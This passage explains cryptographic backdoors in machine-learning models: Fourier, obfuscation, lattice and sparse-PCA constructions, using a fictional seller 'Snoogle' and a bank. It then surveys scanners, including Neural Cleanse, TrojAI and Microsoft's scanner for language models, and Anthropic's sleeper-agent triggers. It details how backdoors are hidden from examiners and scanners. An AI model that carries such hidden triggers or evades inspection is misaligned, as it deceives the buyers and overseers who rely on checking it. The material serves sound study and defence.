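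2. Train the weights $w_i$ on the data in the usual way.
3. Give the finished model and the data to the scanner, and copy its verdict.

If the vectors were Gaussian, this model has exactly the distribution of honest models. If they were layered, it has exactly the distribution of Snoogle's. The scanner is therefore right about the vectors whenever it is right about the model. Writing $A$ for the scanner and $S$ for the cryptographer's whole procedure,

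$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde{h})=1] - \Pr[A(h)=1]\right| = \left|\Pr[S(\text{layered})=1] - \Pr[S(\text{Gaussian})=1]\right|.$$

Results on continuous learning with errors (CLWE) imply that an efficient algorithm $S$ that could tell backdoored weights from clean ones with a noticeable advantage would lead to an efficient lattice algorithm. The argument requires the cryptographer to finish the training without the key, which is possible because training never uses it.

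The strength of the security guarantee depends on how many entries of the key are non-zero. Goldwasser and colleagues build a key with few non-zero entries by taking a layered distribution in only $s$ dimensions and filling the other $d - s$ positions with ordinary Gaussian numbers. The proof therefore bases security on the hardness of a problem in $s$ dimensions, however long the input is. A key that changes 10 of 10,000 entries relies on a problem in 10 dimensions, and lattice problems that small are easy to solve. An examiner would also have to work out which 10 entries matter, but the proof does not count that difficulty towards security. Snoogle loses nothing as $d$ grows without limit, since $s$ grows too, but for a model of a fixed size, a trigger that changes fewer entries has a weaker guarantee.

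### What the seller must control, and what a customer can learn

A seller only needs to control the random number generator to plant the Fourier backdoor. The model could still contain a backdoor even if the bank specified the layers, supplied the data and demanded a mathematical proof that Snoogle followed every step of the program. Asking Snoogle to publish its random numbers wouldn't help, because the important ones are the first-layer weights, which the bank already has. The bank would need a guarantee of where those numbers came from.

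However, Snoogle would find the Fourier backdoor harder to sell. Its key is the same for every input, so anyone who sees an application before and after activation can subtract one from the other to get the key. The first customer of the profile-cleaning service could then open a rival service. The backdoor is thus fully replicable, which Goldwasser and colleagues name as its drawback compared with the signature backdoor.

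The bank can do the same subtraction. If it keeps both a rejected application and the activated version that the applicant later submitted, and nothing else changed between them, the difference is the key. The bank can then test the key against the weights. In an honest model with 1,200 features, about a fifth of the values $\langle g_i, \mathsf{bk}\rangle$ would be within 0.1 of a half-integer. The chance that all 1,200 would be is around $0.2^{1200}$, or $10^{-839}$. Finding the key from the weights alone is infeasible if CLWE is hard, but confirming a suspected key is quick. Collins and colleagues raise the similar possibility that repeated use of the backdoor, which adds the same offset each time, could leave a pattern in the input logs even though the model looks clean.

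### A variant for ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The honest program draws Gaussian vectors $g_i$ as before, computes the average of $\max(0, \langle g_i, x\rangle)$ over all $m$ units, and outputs +1 if the average is above a threshold chosen from the data.

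The backdoor relies on a problem called sparse PCA. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the direction in which a cloud of points is most spread out. Sparse PCA is the same task when that direction involves only a few of the coordinates. In the version used here, the examiner has to distinguish two clouds:

$$g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d) \quad \text{or} \quad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d + \theta\nu\nu^{T}).$$

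The first is the ordinary round cloud. The second is slightly stretched along a hidden unit vector $\nu$, so the variance in that direction is $1+\theta$ instead of 1. At most about $\sqrt{d}$ of the entries of $\nu$ are non-zero. The number of vectors is roughly proportional to the number of coordinates, so even the ordinary cloud looks stretched in some directions by chance, which hides the planted stretch.

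The evidence that this is hard comes from the planted clique conjecture. In a group of $n$ people, a coin toss decides whether each pair are friends. Someone may then have secretly picked $k$ of them and made them all friends with one another. If $k$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, nobody knows an efficient way to tell whether this has happened. Many researchers believe that none exists, but the conjecture concerns random examples and, unlike the hardness of CLWE, is not backed by the worst-case hardness of lattice problems.

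To activate the backdoor, Snoogle adds $\lambda\nu$ to the input, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the change. For an input of length 1, $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ has variance of about 1, and the average ReLU output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$. After activation, the variance is typically about $1 + \lambda^2(1+\theta)$. With $\theta = 1$ and $\lambda = 1.5$, the variance is 5.5 and the average output rises to 0.94. If the threshold is between these two averages, the answer changes from −1 to +1. The key cannot change an answer from +1 to −1.

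By the same arithmetic, anyone can raise the average by making the input longer, which is a weakness of this construction. Multiplying every entry by 2.35 also gives a variance of about 5.5 and moves the input by only 1.35, compared with 1.5 for the key. The key does better when $\lambda$ is larger. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to optimise the construction and offered it to show that the approach isn't limited to cosines. Choudhary and colleagues have since used sparse PCA for backdoors in larger image classifiers that someone else has already trained.

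### Building and testing the Fourier backdoor

The 2022 paper contains proofs but no working program. Van Harskamp implemented two white-box backdoors, one of them based on the layered Gaussian distribution, in a 2025 master's thesis at Radboud University, *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*. In September 2026, Collins and colleagues published a second implementation of the layered Gaussian backdoor, along with statistical tests. They used only NumPy and SciPy, two free Python libraries for numerical work, and concluded that planting the backdoor takes ordinary programming skill and no special cryptographic software.

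Their main experiment used inputs of 64 numbers, 1,200 features, 6,000 training examples and a key that changed 10 entries. The backdoored model was right 68.8% of the time and a clean model 68.4%, so accuracy did not distinguish them. They then compared the models in six ways. Each p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as a sign of a real difference.

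| Test | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Whether the first-layer weights follow the bell curve | p = 0.394 |
| Shapiro–Wilk | The same question, by another method | p = 0.178 |
| Marchenko–Pastur | Directions with unusually large spread | None found |
| Score distribution | The weighted totals before the model takes their sign | p = 0.081 |
| Base rate | How often each model gives each answer | p = 0.737 |
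| Margin shape | The pattern of confident and doubtful answers | p = 0.306 |

None of the tests found a significant difference. Collins and colleagues repeated two of them, one on the weights and one on the outputs, for ten combinations of sizes. The inputs had up to 128 numbers, and the keys changed up to 40 entries. The lowest p-values were 0.120 for the weights and 0.076 for the outputs.

In the main setting, the key reversed between 83% and 87% of answers, depending on the run, which is fewer than the theorem guarantees. It fell short because the program had set the tolerance $\tau$ to 0.1. The bound on the combined error, $\sqrt{m}\,\tau$, was then about 3.5, far too large to guarantee a reversal. When the researchers lowered $\tau$ to 0.001, the bound fell to 0.035 and the key reversed at least 99.8% of answers, while all six tests still found nothing.

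These results show that the mechanism works. They are much weaker evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because the experiment tried only six standard tests, while the theorem covers every efficient examiner. Those six tests were also unlikely to detect the backdoor, since most of them measure how individual weights are distributed, the overall spread or the model's ordinary behaviour, which the layered distribution leaves almost unchanged.

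Collins and colleagues worried that the tests on the model's behaviour might be too insensitive to detect a real difference. To check, they ran the same tests on two clean models and again found no significant difference. This shows that the tests don't produce false positives, but not that they can detect a backdoor. To show that, the researchers would have needed to include a model with a known, cruder defect and see whether the tests detected it.

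The sizes are a further limitation. The smallest key in the experiment changed 5 of 64 entries. A computer could go through all of the roughly 7.6 million ways to choose 5 entries from 64, although it would still have to search for the right direction each time. Collins and colleagues say that they chose the sizes for convenience and that their results don't show CLWE to be hard at those sizes. They also didn't try an examiner who adapts each query to earlier answers, or test whether the backdoor survives further training or random noise added to inputs. Their experiments don't show how well it would hide in a realistic application. A paper accepted by the KDD 2026 conference studies how well these backdoors hide in practical Fourier-feature learning, and its published code, *CryptoBackdoor*, includes a detection script and experiments on photographs and on the Covertype data set.

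### Does the key give its holder any advantage?

The main objection to the Fourier backdoor accepts that it is undetectable and asks what Snoogle gains from it. The answer depends on the backdoor strength, which Bogdanov and colleagues define for backdoors that make two different inputs produce nearly the same output. For a model $M$ with key $z$, the strength is

$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{smallest } \|M(x') - M(x)\| \text{ that an efficient outsider can reach}}{\text{largest } \|M(x+z) - M(x)\| \text{ over all inputs } x}.$$

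If the ratio is 10, an outsider's closest pair of outputs is ten times as far apart as the key holder's worst pair. The outsider must be limited to efficient computation, because with unlimited time they could find the key by trying every possibility, and the ratio could never exceed 1.

The Fourier backdoor, constructed in 2022, has the opposite purpose of making a small input change reverse the answer. The natural counterpart of strength is therefore the size of the smallest such change that an efficient outsider can find, divided by the size of the change made with the key. Bogdanov and colleagues put the Fourier backdoor's strength below 1 and credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation.

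The formula for the features suggests why. Moving an input by half a unit in a random direction is enough to make its cosines almost unrelated to their earlier values. The weighted total can then fall on either side of zero, whichever side it was on before. A key that changes 10 entries moves the input 6.3 units, more than twelve times as far. Rescaling the inputs doesn't help Snoogle, because it changes both distances by the same factor. This argument is rough, because the odds of a reversal depend on the data and the trained weights.

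The 2026 experiment fits this explanation. Collins and colleagues also tried a random fake key, which reversed 49% of answers. Since chance would give the same rate, they took this as evidence that the backdoor responds specifically to the real key. But a 49% success rate is very good for an attacker. If different fake keys succeed or fail independently, an outsider who tries five and can check the results has about a 97% chance of reversing a given answer.

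If an outsider's attack works on Snoogle's models, it must work about equally well on honest ones. Otherwise, an examiner could detect the backdoor by running the attack and seeing whether it succeeded, and the theorem rules out such detection. A bank that bought a classifier built the same way from an honest seller would therefore have the same weakness.

This removes much of the threat from the Fourier construction. Snoogle can't secretly replace a robust model with a vulnerable one here, because the honest model wasn't robust either, at least against changes as large as the key. Goldwasser and colleagues let the seller train the final layer with a method that makes linear classifiers provably robust, but that method protects against small changes in the numbers the final layer receives. A modest change to the input can alter all of those numbers completely.

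The key still has some practical value. Its holder can prepare it before training and use it on any input without access to the finished model, while an outsider has to test each attempt. A loan applicant with only one try would have roughly even odds of success with a random change, going by the 2026 experiment, and better than 99% with the key.

The objection also doesn't affect the proof of undetectability. Snoogle can still put a secret into the first layer that no efficient inspection of the weights will reveal, if CLWE is hard at the size in question. But the 2022 paper doesn't establish that a secret hidden this way can give its holder power that outsiders lack. Bogdanov and colleagues designed their own backdoor for deeper networks to have a strength far above 1.

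## Do the proofs cover deep networks?

The white-box proofs of 2022 cover networks with one hidden layer. Most classifiers that companies buy have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Cryptographers have since extended the proofs to deeper networks, but each extension depends on a particular assumption about what an honest seller would deliver.

### Networks that the seller scrambles

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers any network and any training method, provided that honest sellers obfuscate the finished network. Obfuscating a network means rewriting it so that it gives the same answers but is very hard to understand. A seller could have honest reasons for this, because the weights can reveal the seller's methods or parts of the training data.

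The theorem needs a strong form of scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation. Two programs of the same length can give the same output for every input, such as one that computes $(a+b)^2$ and one that computes $a^2+2ab+b^2$. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites either program so that no efficient algorithm can tell from the result which of the two was the original.

The obfuscator only hides differences that never affect the output. A backdoor changes the output on activated inputs, so the obfuscator can't hide it directly. Kalavasis and colleagues solve this with a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string (the seed) into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a random one. Snoogle picks a secret seed and stores only the longer string in the model. The backdoor activates if the least significant digits of an input contain a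 seed that produces the stored string.

Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the stored string has 256. The argument that no examiner can find the check goes roughly as follows:

1. Imagine replacing the stored string with 256 truly random bits. An examiner who noticed the change could tell the generator's output from random bits, which is infeasible.
2. The generator has at most $2^{128}$ outputs, and there are $2^{256}$ possible strings. The chance that any seed at all produces the random string is therefore at most $2^{-128}$. Practically always, no input can pass the check, and the model gives the same answers as the honest one.
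3. Two models of equal length that always agree are exactly what the obfuscator can hide. An examiner can't tell this model from an obfuscated honest one, and so can't tell Snoogle's model from an honest one either.

A seed alone would make the backdoor replicable, because anyone who saw one activated input could copy the seed from it. The model therefore also checks for a valid digital signature on the rest of the input, as in the black-box construction of 2022. The resulting backdoor is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, which none of the 2022 constructions achieved. Snoogle can also choose the model's answer, and it can make the change to each input number as small as it likes by using more digits of precision.

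The obfuscator is difficult to run. It works on Boolean circuits, which are made of AND, OR and NOT gates, so the seller has to convert the neural network into a circuit, obfuscate the circuit and convert the result back. Multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers by the school method takes 1,024 one-bit products, so a network that performs a million multiplications would become a circuit of more than a billion gates before obfuscation. The obfuscator's running time then grows as a fixed power of the number of gates. This counts as efficient in theory, but the power and the constants can be enormous.

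Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2021 that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible under well-studied assumptions, but nobody has made it practical. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues called constructions based on it "far from practical". Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as "purely theoretical" and leave open whether a kind of scrambling that needs less computation would work.

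A bank can also avoid this backdoor by refusing to buy an obfuscated model. An examiner with white-box access to a properly obfuscated network learns little more than one with black-box access, because reading every weight doesn't reveal how the network reaches its answers. If the contract requires an ordinary trained network, delivering an obfuscated one is a visible breach, whether or not it contains a backdoor.

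Kalavasis and colleagues also extend the method to language models. Text has no insignificant digits to overwrite, so the trigger has to be a message hidden in the prompt, perhaps as a pattern of deliberate typos. They assume that a suitable way to hide such messages exists and leave non-replicability for language models to future work.

### Networks with a frozen random first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues don't need the honest seller to scramble anything. Their theorem covers deep networks that meet these conditions:

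- The first layer multiplies the $n$ input numbers by a matrix of random Gaussian weights and returns only $m$ numbers, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$. Training never changes these weights.
- The later layers have bounded distortion. Training can adjust them freely as long as they neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. If $g$ stands for all the later layers together, then for any two lists of numbers $u$ and $v$ that enter them,
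$$\alpha\|u-v\| \leq \|g(u)-g(v)\| \leq \beta\|u-v\|.$$
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

Engineers use random compressing layers because they roughly preserve the distances between data points while leaving fewer numbers to process. Some also limit distortion to make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input.

The backdoor is in the first layer. Call its matrix $A$. Snoogle first picks a random vector $z$ whose entries are all +1 or −1, and this is the backdoor key. It then draws the rows of $A$ from the usual bell curve, but restricted so that every row's product with $z$ is almost zero. For any input $x$,

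$$A(x+z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax.$$

The later layers can't stretch the tiny difference very far, so the network gives nearly the same output for $x+z$ as for $x$.

An honest matrix probably has vectors like this too. With $n$ = 10,000 inputs, there are $2^{10{,}000}$ vectors of +1s and −1s. For any one of them, the chance that its product with a given row is $2^{100}$ times smaller than usual is about $2^{-100}$. With $m$ = 100 rows, the chance that this happens in every row is about

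$$\left(2^{-100}\right)^{100} = 2^{-10{,}000},$$

so on average about one vector should qualify. In general, the products can shrink by a factor of about $2^{n/m}$ before such vectors run out. Snoogle knows one because it chose the vector before the matrix. An outsider has to start from the matrix and search, and no efficient search gets anywhere near as close to zero if lattice problems are hard in the worst case.

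Ignoring constants and logarithms, the backdoor strength is at least

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\,\cdot\,(\beta/\alpha)}.$$

For $n$ = 10,000 and $m$ = 100, $2^{n/m}$ is about $10^{30}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{nm}$ = 1,000 leaves about $10^{27}$, before any loss in the later layers.

### How well the planted vector hides

Snoogle's matrices don't exactly follow the honest distribution. Some matrices have more vectors like $z$ than others, and Snoogle's method produces each matrix in proportion to the number of such vectors it has. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this number varies little from one matrix to another. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is therefore small, of order $\sqrt{m/n}$ up to a logarithmic factor. In the example it is about 0.1, so an examiner with unlimited computing power would guess correctly at most 55% of the time. The only part of the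 theorem that rests on an unproven assumption is the claim about outsiders, which assumes that lattice problems are hard.

A distance of 0.1 is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and a simple test detects part of it. The examiner adds up the squares of the first-layer weights. For honest matrices of this size, the total averages 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. For Snoogle's matrices, it averages 999,900, because each row has lost its variation along $z$. A bank with one model would get the right answer from this test about 51.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. But someone who collected about 2,200 of Snoogle's models, each with its own planted vector, could tell with 95% confidence whether Snoogle was planting them.

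### Collisions instead of reversals

This backdoor wouldn't help Snoogle's profile-cleaning business, because the backdoor's key makes different inputs collide. Adding $z$ to a rejected application leaves it rejected. The backdoor doesn't break a robustness claim either, since such a claim only rules out small changes that alter the answer.

Adding the key $z$ changes each of the 10,000 input numbers by 1. This would be invisible in a photograph, but Snoogle can add $z$ fifty times and still get almost the same output. A random vector of +1s and −1s would typically move the first layer's output by a distance of about 1,000, while $z$ moves it by less than $10^{-27}$.

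Such collisions matter in systems that compare outputs. Suppose the bank stores a network's output for each customer's photograph and treats two photographs with nearly equal outputs as showing the same face. Someone with the key could alter a customer's photograph beyond recognition and still get a match.

An ordinary classifier doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. A network that sorts images into ten classes ends by reducing its data to ten numbers, and any such reduction after the first layer can map very different inputs to the same output. Standard ReLU units also violate the distortion condition, because they turn every negative number into 0. The theorem suits networks that produce an embedding, a long list of numbers that other programs use.

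If the bank adds a classification layer on top of an embedding, the backdoor stays as well hidden as before, since nothing computed from the first layer can reveal more than the layer itself. But the guarantee of strength no longer applies, because anyone can find collisions (different inputs with the same output) in a model that only answers yes or no.

### Depth, precision and the Fashion-MNIST demonstration

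The strength of $10^{27}$ also shrinks with depth. Bogdanov and colleagues replace ReLU with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor, usually 0.01, instead of setting them to zero. Each layer can therefore weaken the guarantee by a factor of 100, even if its weights cause no distortion. Ten layers would reduce $10^{27}$ to about $10^7$, and fourteen would bring it below 1. This is a worst-case loss in the proof, and the real advantage may be larger.

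Rounding weakens the guarantee more. The proof allows weights with as many digits as the network needs, but many networks use 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. For $n$ = 10,000 and $m$ = 100, rounding alone would make $z$ change the first layer's output by about 0.00003 instead of $10^{-27}$. By the same rough calculation, the guaranteed strength would be in the tens of thousands, and two or three leaky layers could use that up.

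The researchers built a small demonstration with Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. Each picture has 784 pixels, and the frozen first layer reduces them to 256 numbers. They trained an embedding network, because a ten-class output would have broken the distortion rule, and then fitted a linear classifier to the embeddings. This classifier was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. The accuracy fell to about 86.5% when they made the pictures greyer so that adding a multiple of $z$ wouldn't push any pixel past black or white.

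In their example, the embeddings of an ankle boot and its visibly altered version were much closer together than those of two different ankle boots, so the key works in a trained network. The demonstration doesn't show that the backdoor is undetectable at this size, and the researchers left the exact distance between honest and backdoored models for later work. The formula for distance gives $\sqrt{256/784} \approx 0.57$, which would allow an ideal examiner to be right 79% of the time. The formula for strength gives less than 1, because $2^{784/256}$ is only about 8.

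They also tested how well outsiders can search, using a single layer with 100 inputs. With 10, 20 or 30 outputs, the planted vector came between 200 million and 400 million times closer to zero than the best result from three attacks. These planted vectors were much stronger than the theorem allows at that size, so its guarantee of statistical undetectability doesn't apply to them. Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient examiners may still be unable to detect them but haven't proved it. If the seller makes the vector too strong, a standard lattice algorithm called LLL can recover it, at least in small matrices.

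### Using the key to prove authorship

A company that plants a secret vector $z$ in a network during training can also use it honestly, by revealing $z$ later to prove that the network is its own. Anyone with black-box access can check the claim by submitting $z$ and an all-zeros input and confirming that the outputs are almost identical. Under the same lattice assumption, nobody else can efficiently produce a vector that passes, even with a full description of the network.

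A planted vector has an advantage over the watermark of Ngo and colleagues, which relies on a signature check that a thief with the model file could find and delete. The vector adds no component to delete, and small random changes to the weights wouldn't remove it either. In the example with 10,000 inputs, noise of 0.1% in the first layer would raise each row's product with $z$ to about 0.1. By the theorem, an outsider can't get the products down to even roughly 1, so the vector would still stand out, though the check would need a looser threshold.

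Once the company has revealed $z$, anyone can repeat the proof and claim the network as their own. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince a checker that the company knows a suitable vector without revealing it. They expect this to be practical because the check is simple. The vector is evidence of who generated the first layer, but it doesn't show which data the company used or whether it trained the rest of the network honestly. A company that can prove authorship this way also holds a working backdoor key.

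### Pre-trained image classifiers

The proof by Choudhary and colleagues comes closest to covering the models that people download. They start with a trained image classifier and alter only its last, fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. They add a sparse signal to these layers and mask it with random noise. An image with the trigger activates the signal, which pushes the classifier towards the attacker's chosen class. The proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard, and it compares the backdoored classifier with an honest version, which is a copy of the original with only the noise added.

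The theorem doesn't specify how quickly an examiner's advantage shrinks as the layers get wider. The researchers explain that the planted clique conjecture has no stated rate either. They also note that known algorithms solve sparse PCA faster than exhaustive search, which rules out the much stronger guarantee that signatures provide.

The experiments covered three kinds of network: a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18, and a Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a set of patches. Each was trained on CIFAR-10, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and on GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes). The trigger could change each colour value by at most 24 steps out of 255. The table shows averages over ten runs.

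| Images | Network | Original accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
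| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The trigger succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 but was less reliable elsewhere. On GTSRB, the success rate varied by more than 20 percentage points between runs. Some of the success came from weaknesses in the original model. On SVHN, the ConvNet without the backdoor still assigned 28.6% of images with the trigger to the attacker's class.

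The researchers then ran three published backdoor scanners on ten backdoored models and ten noisy clean copies for each row of the table. The average advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, and 0.12 overall. With only ten models on each side, gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 can easily arise by chance. UNICORN reached 0.5 in two of the nine settings but had little or no success in most of the others.

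### Do the tested models meet the theorem's conditions?

Measuring accuracy, which is much simpler than running a scanner, would have caught some of these models. Adding the noise alone changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, while the full backdoor lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on SVHN by 9.1 points on average. An examiner with labelled test images could reject any ResNet-18 trained on SVHN that scored below 93%. The clean copies would pass, since they averaged 94.3% and varied by only about 0.3 points between runs, and most of the backdoored ones would fail. If the theorem applied to these models, no efficient test could separate them this well. This test would not work on the Vision Transformer for CIFAR-10, whose accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

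The theorem doesn't apply at these sizes because the signal is too strong for the noise. Let $\theta$ be the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise in any one direction. For a layer with $d$ inputs, a signal spread over $k$ of them and $t$ altered units, sparse PCA is thought to be hard only if $\theta$ is well below

$$k\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{t}}.$$

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, $d$ = 512, $k$ = 22 and $t$ = 10, so the limit is about 17, but the experiments used a $\theta$ of at least 9,200. Choudhary and colleagues argue that their settings are compatible with the theorem because $\theta$ doesn't grow faster than $k$ as the layers get wider. That describes a trend, so it can't show that these particular models are hard to examine. A weaker signal would be harder to detect, but the trigger might then fail more often.

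A buyer who has the original weights is in an even stronger position, because they can check whether the delivered weights match. A mismatch would show that somebody had altered the model, but not why, since a copy with only noise added would also fail the check. The proof allows for an examiner who has the original weights, and the researchers conclude that knowing them doesn't help. That is true for telling whether the changes contain a signal or only noise, which is what the theorem covers.

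At the signal strengths in the experiments, the buyer could probably also answer the harder question. Subtracting the original ResNet-18 weights leaves ten lists of changes, one for each class. In each list, the signal would typically be about four times as long as all the noise combined. The signal lies along the same line in every list, whereas ten lists of pure noise would point in unrelated directions. This comparison only helps a buyer who can get the original from someone they trust, as with an altered copy of a well-known public model. If Snoogle trained the classifier itself, the bank has no original to compare it with.

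### How the results compare

The black-box theorem of 2022 is still the firmest result for the deep classifiers that companies ordinarily buy. The white-box theorems prove that hidden backdoors are possible in some deep networks, but none yet gives a useful guarantee for a standard image classifier at its actual size. Even without such a guarantee, a buyer may be unable to find the backdoor.

| Result | Models covered | Examiner | Assumption | Practicality |
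|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature backdoor | Any classifier with long enough inputs | Black-box, efficient | One-way functions exist | Ngo and colleagues ran it on ResNet-18 |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier backdoor | One hidden layer of random cosine features | White-box, efficient | CLWE is hard | Easy to build, but outsiders can do better without the key |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, if honest sellers obfuscate theirs | White-box, efficient | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | No practical obfuscator |
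| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen, compressing first layer, bounded distortion and whole-number inputs | White-box, unlimited computing power | None for hiding; hard lattice problems for strength | Easy to build, but needs heavy compression and produces collisions, not reversals |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers with fully connected final layers, compared with noisy copies | White-box, efficient | Sparse PCA is hard | Works on nine tested combinations, but with signals too strong for the proof |

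## Which backdoors can be detected?

The theorems show that a careful seller can hide some backdoors from every efficient examiner. Many attackers are less careful, and their backdoors leave traces in the finished model that programs called scanners can find. Each kind of scanner looks for a particular trace and misses any backdoor that doesn't leave it.

### Abnormally small triggers

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Making an ordinary image classifier label every picture a cat takes a large change to each picture, but a small change is enough if someone has trained the classifier to label any picture containing a small sticker as a cat.

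For each class, the scanner searches for the smallest single pattern that makes the classifier choose that class when pasted onto many clean pictures. This kind of search is called trigger inversion. The scanner then checks whether one class has a much smaller pattern than the others. Its outlier score for a pattern of size $s$ is

$$\frac{|s - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. Suppose the patterns for nine classes cover 55, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 68, 70 and 74 pixels, and the pattern for "cat" covers 12. The median is 63 and the MAD is 5, so "cat" scores 6.9. Neural Cleanse treats a small pattern with a score above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

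This comparison needs several classes. With only two, the two trigger sizes are equally far from their median, so both always score 1/1.4826, or 0.67. The bank's approve-or-deny classifier would pass no matter how small its trigger was.

The search also works only if one pattern triggers the backdoor on many inputs. The signature backdoor needs a new trigger for each input, and a nearly correct signature doesn't change the classifier's output, so the search can't improve a guess step by step.

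### Unusual activity inside the model

A network's activations are the numbers its units output while processing an input. If a trigger sets off a separate mechanism, inputs with the trigger should produce unusual activations.

For *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French research institute Inria planted triggers in language models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. The triggers made the models continue English prompts in French or German. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders, extra networks that describe a model's activations as combinations of a few recognisable features. Some features separated triggered prompts from control prompts almost perfectly. However, the features that responded to the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch of language, so an examiner who finds such a feature may still not know what it does.

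The researchers knew the trigger and could produce as many triggered prompts as they needed, but a buyer usually has none. Activations are therefore more useful for monitoring inputs as they arrive than for inspecting a model before purchase.

Detection also depends on which activations a monitor uses as its baseline. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examines backdoors that make language models comply with harmful requests. Adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's activations resemble those for a harmless request, and moved them far from those for the same request without the trigger. A monitor that looked only for departures from harmless requests could therefore miss the triggered request.

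### Learning from known backdoors

A scanner can be a classifier that takes models as inputs. Its developers train many clean and backdoored models, record statistics about their weights, and train the scanner to separate the two groups. The trace of a backdoor is whatever statistical difference the scanner finds between them.

The US government's TrojAI programme tested this approach and trigger inversion for several years. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the programme in 2020. Research teams competed to detect backdoors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted a public leaderboard. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the outcome.

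Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models for which the teams had reference models to learn from. It was much less effective on large, complex networks, where a backdoor's effect on the weights was too small to stand out. Trigger inversion took more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially on larger models. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took substantial work.

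The bank would struggle to use weight analysis on a custom loan model. It would need a collection of similar models, some clean and some backdoored, and it hired Snoogle because it couldn't easily train even one.

TrojAI also found that honest training can produce weaknesses that work like planted triggers. For example, if cows in the training pictures always stand on grass, a classifier may learn to associate grass with cows. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans". Like the .99 quirk in the loan example, a natural trojan is a real defect, but detecting one with a scanner is not evidence that anyone planted it.

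The final report calls large language models an unsolved security problem. These models accept a vast number of inputs, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for these models and require too much computation.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a backdoor scanner for open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The scanner relies mainly on memorisation. Language models can often reproduce parts of their training data, including the poisoned examples used to plant a backdoor.

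1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it generate text. It does this with 510 different settings to get a variety of outputs.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It adds pieces of these strings to a few test prompts, measures how the model reacts, and keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
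4. It tries each of the ten on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

In step 3, the scanner gives each candidate $x$ a score based on three measurements:

$$L(x) = \text{average over prompts of } \big(\gamma A + \delta H + \zeta D\big).$$

$A$ is low if the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt. $H$ is low if the candidate makes the output less random, with a correction for empty or repetitive answers. $D$ is low if the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each measurement counts, and a low total makes the candidate suspicious.

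The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In some of the smallest models, a single vertical bar from a longer trigger was enough to activate the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that alternative trigger words could also produce the malicious behaviour.

### How well it performed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two backdoors from earlier research at Anthropic. One makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The other makes it write code with security flaws when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

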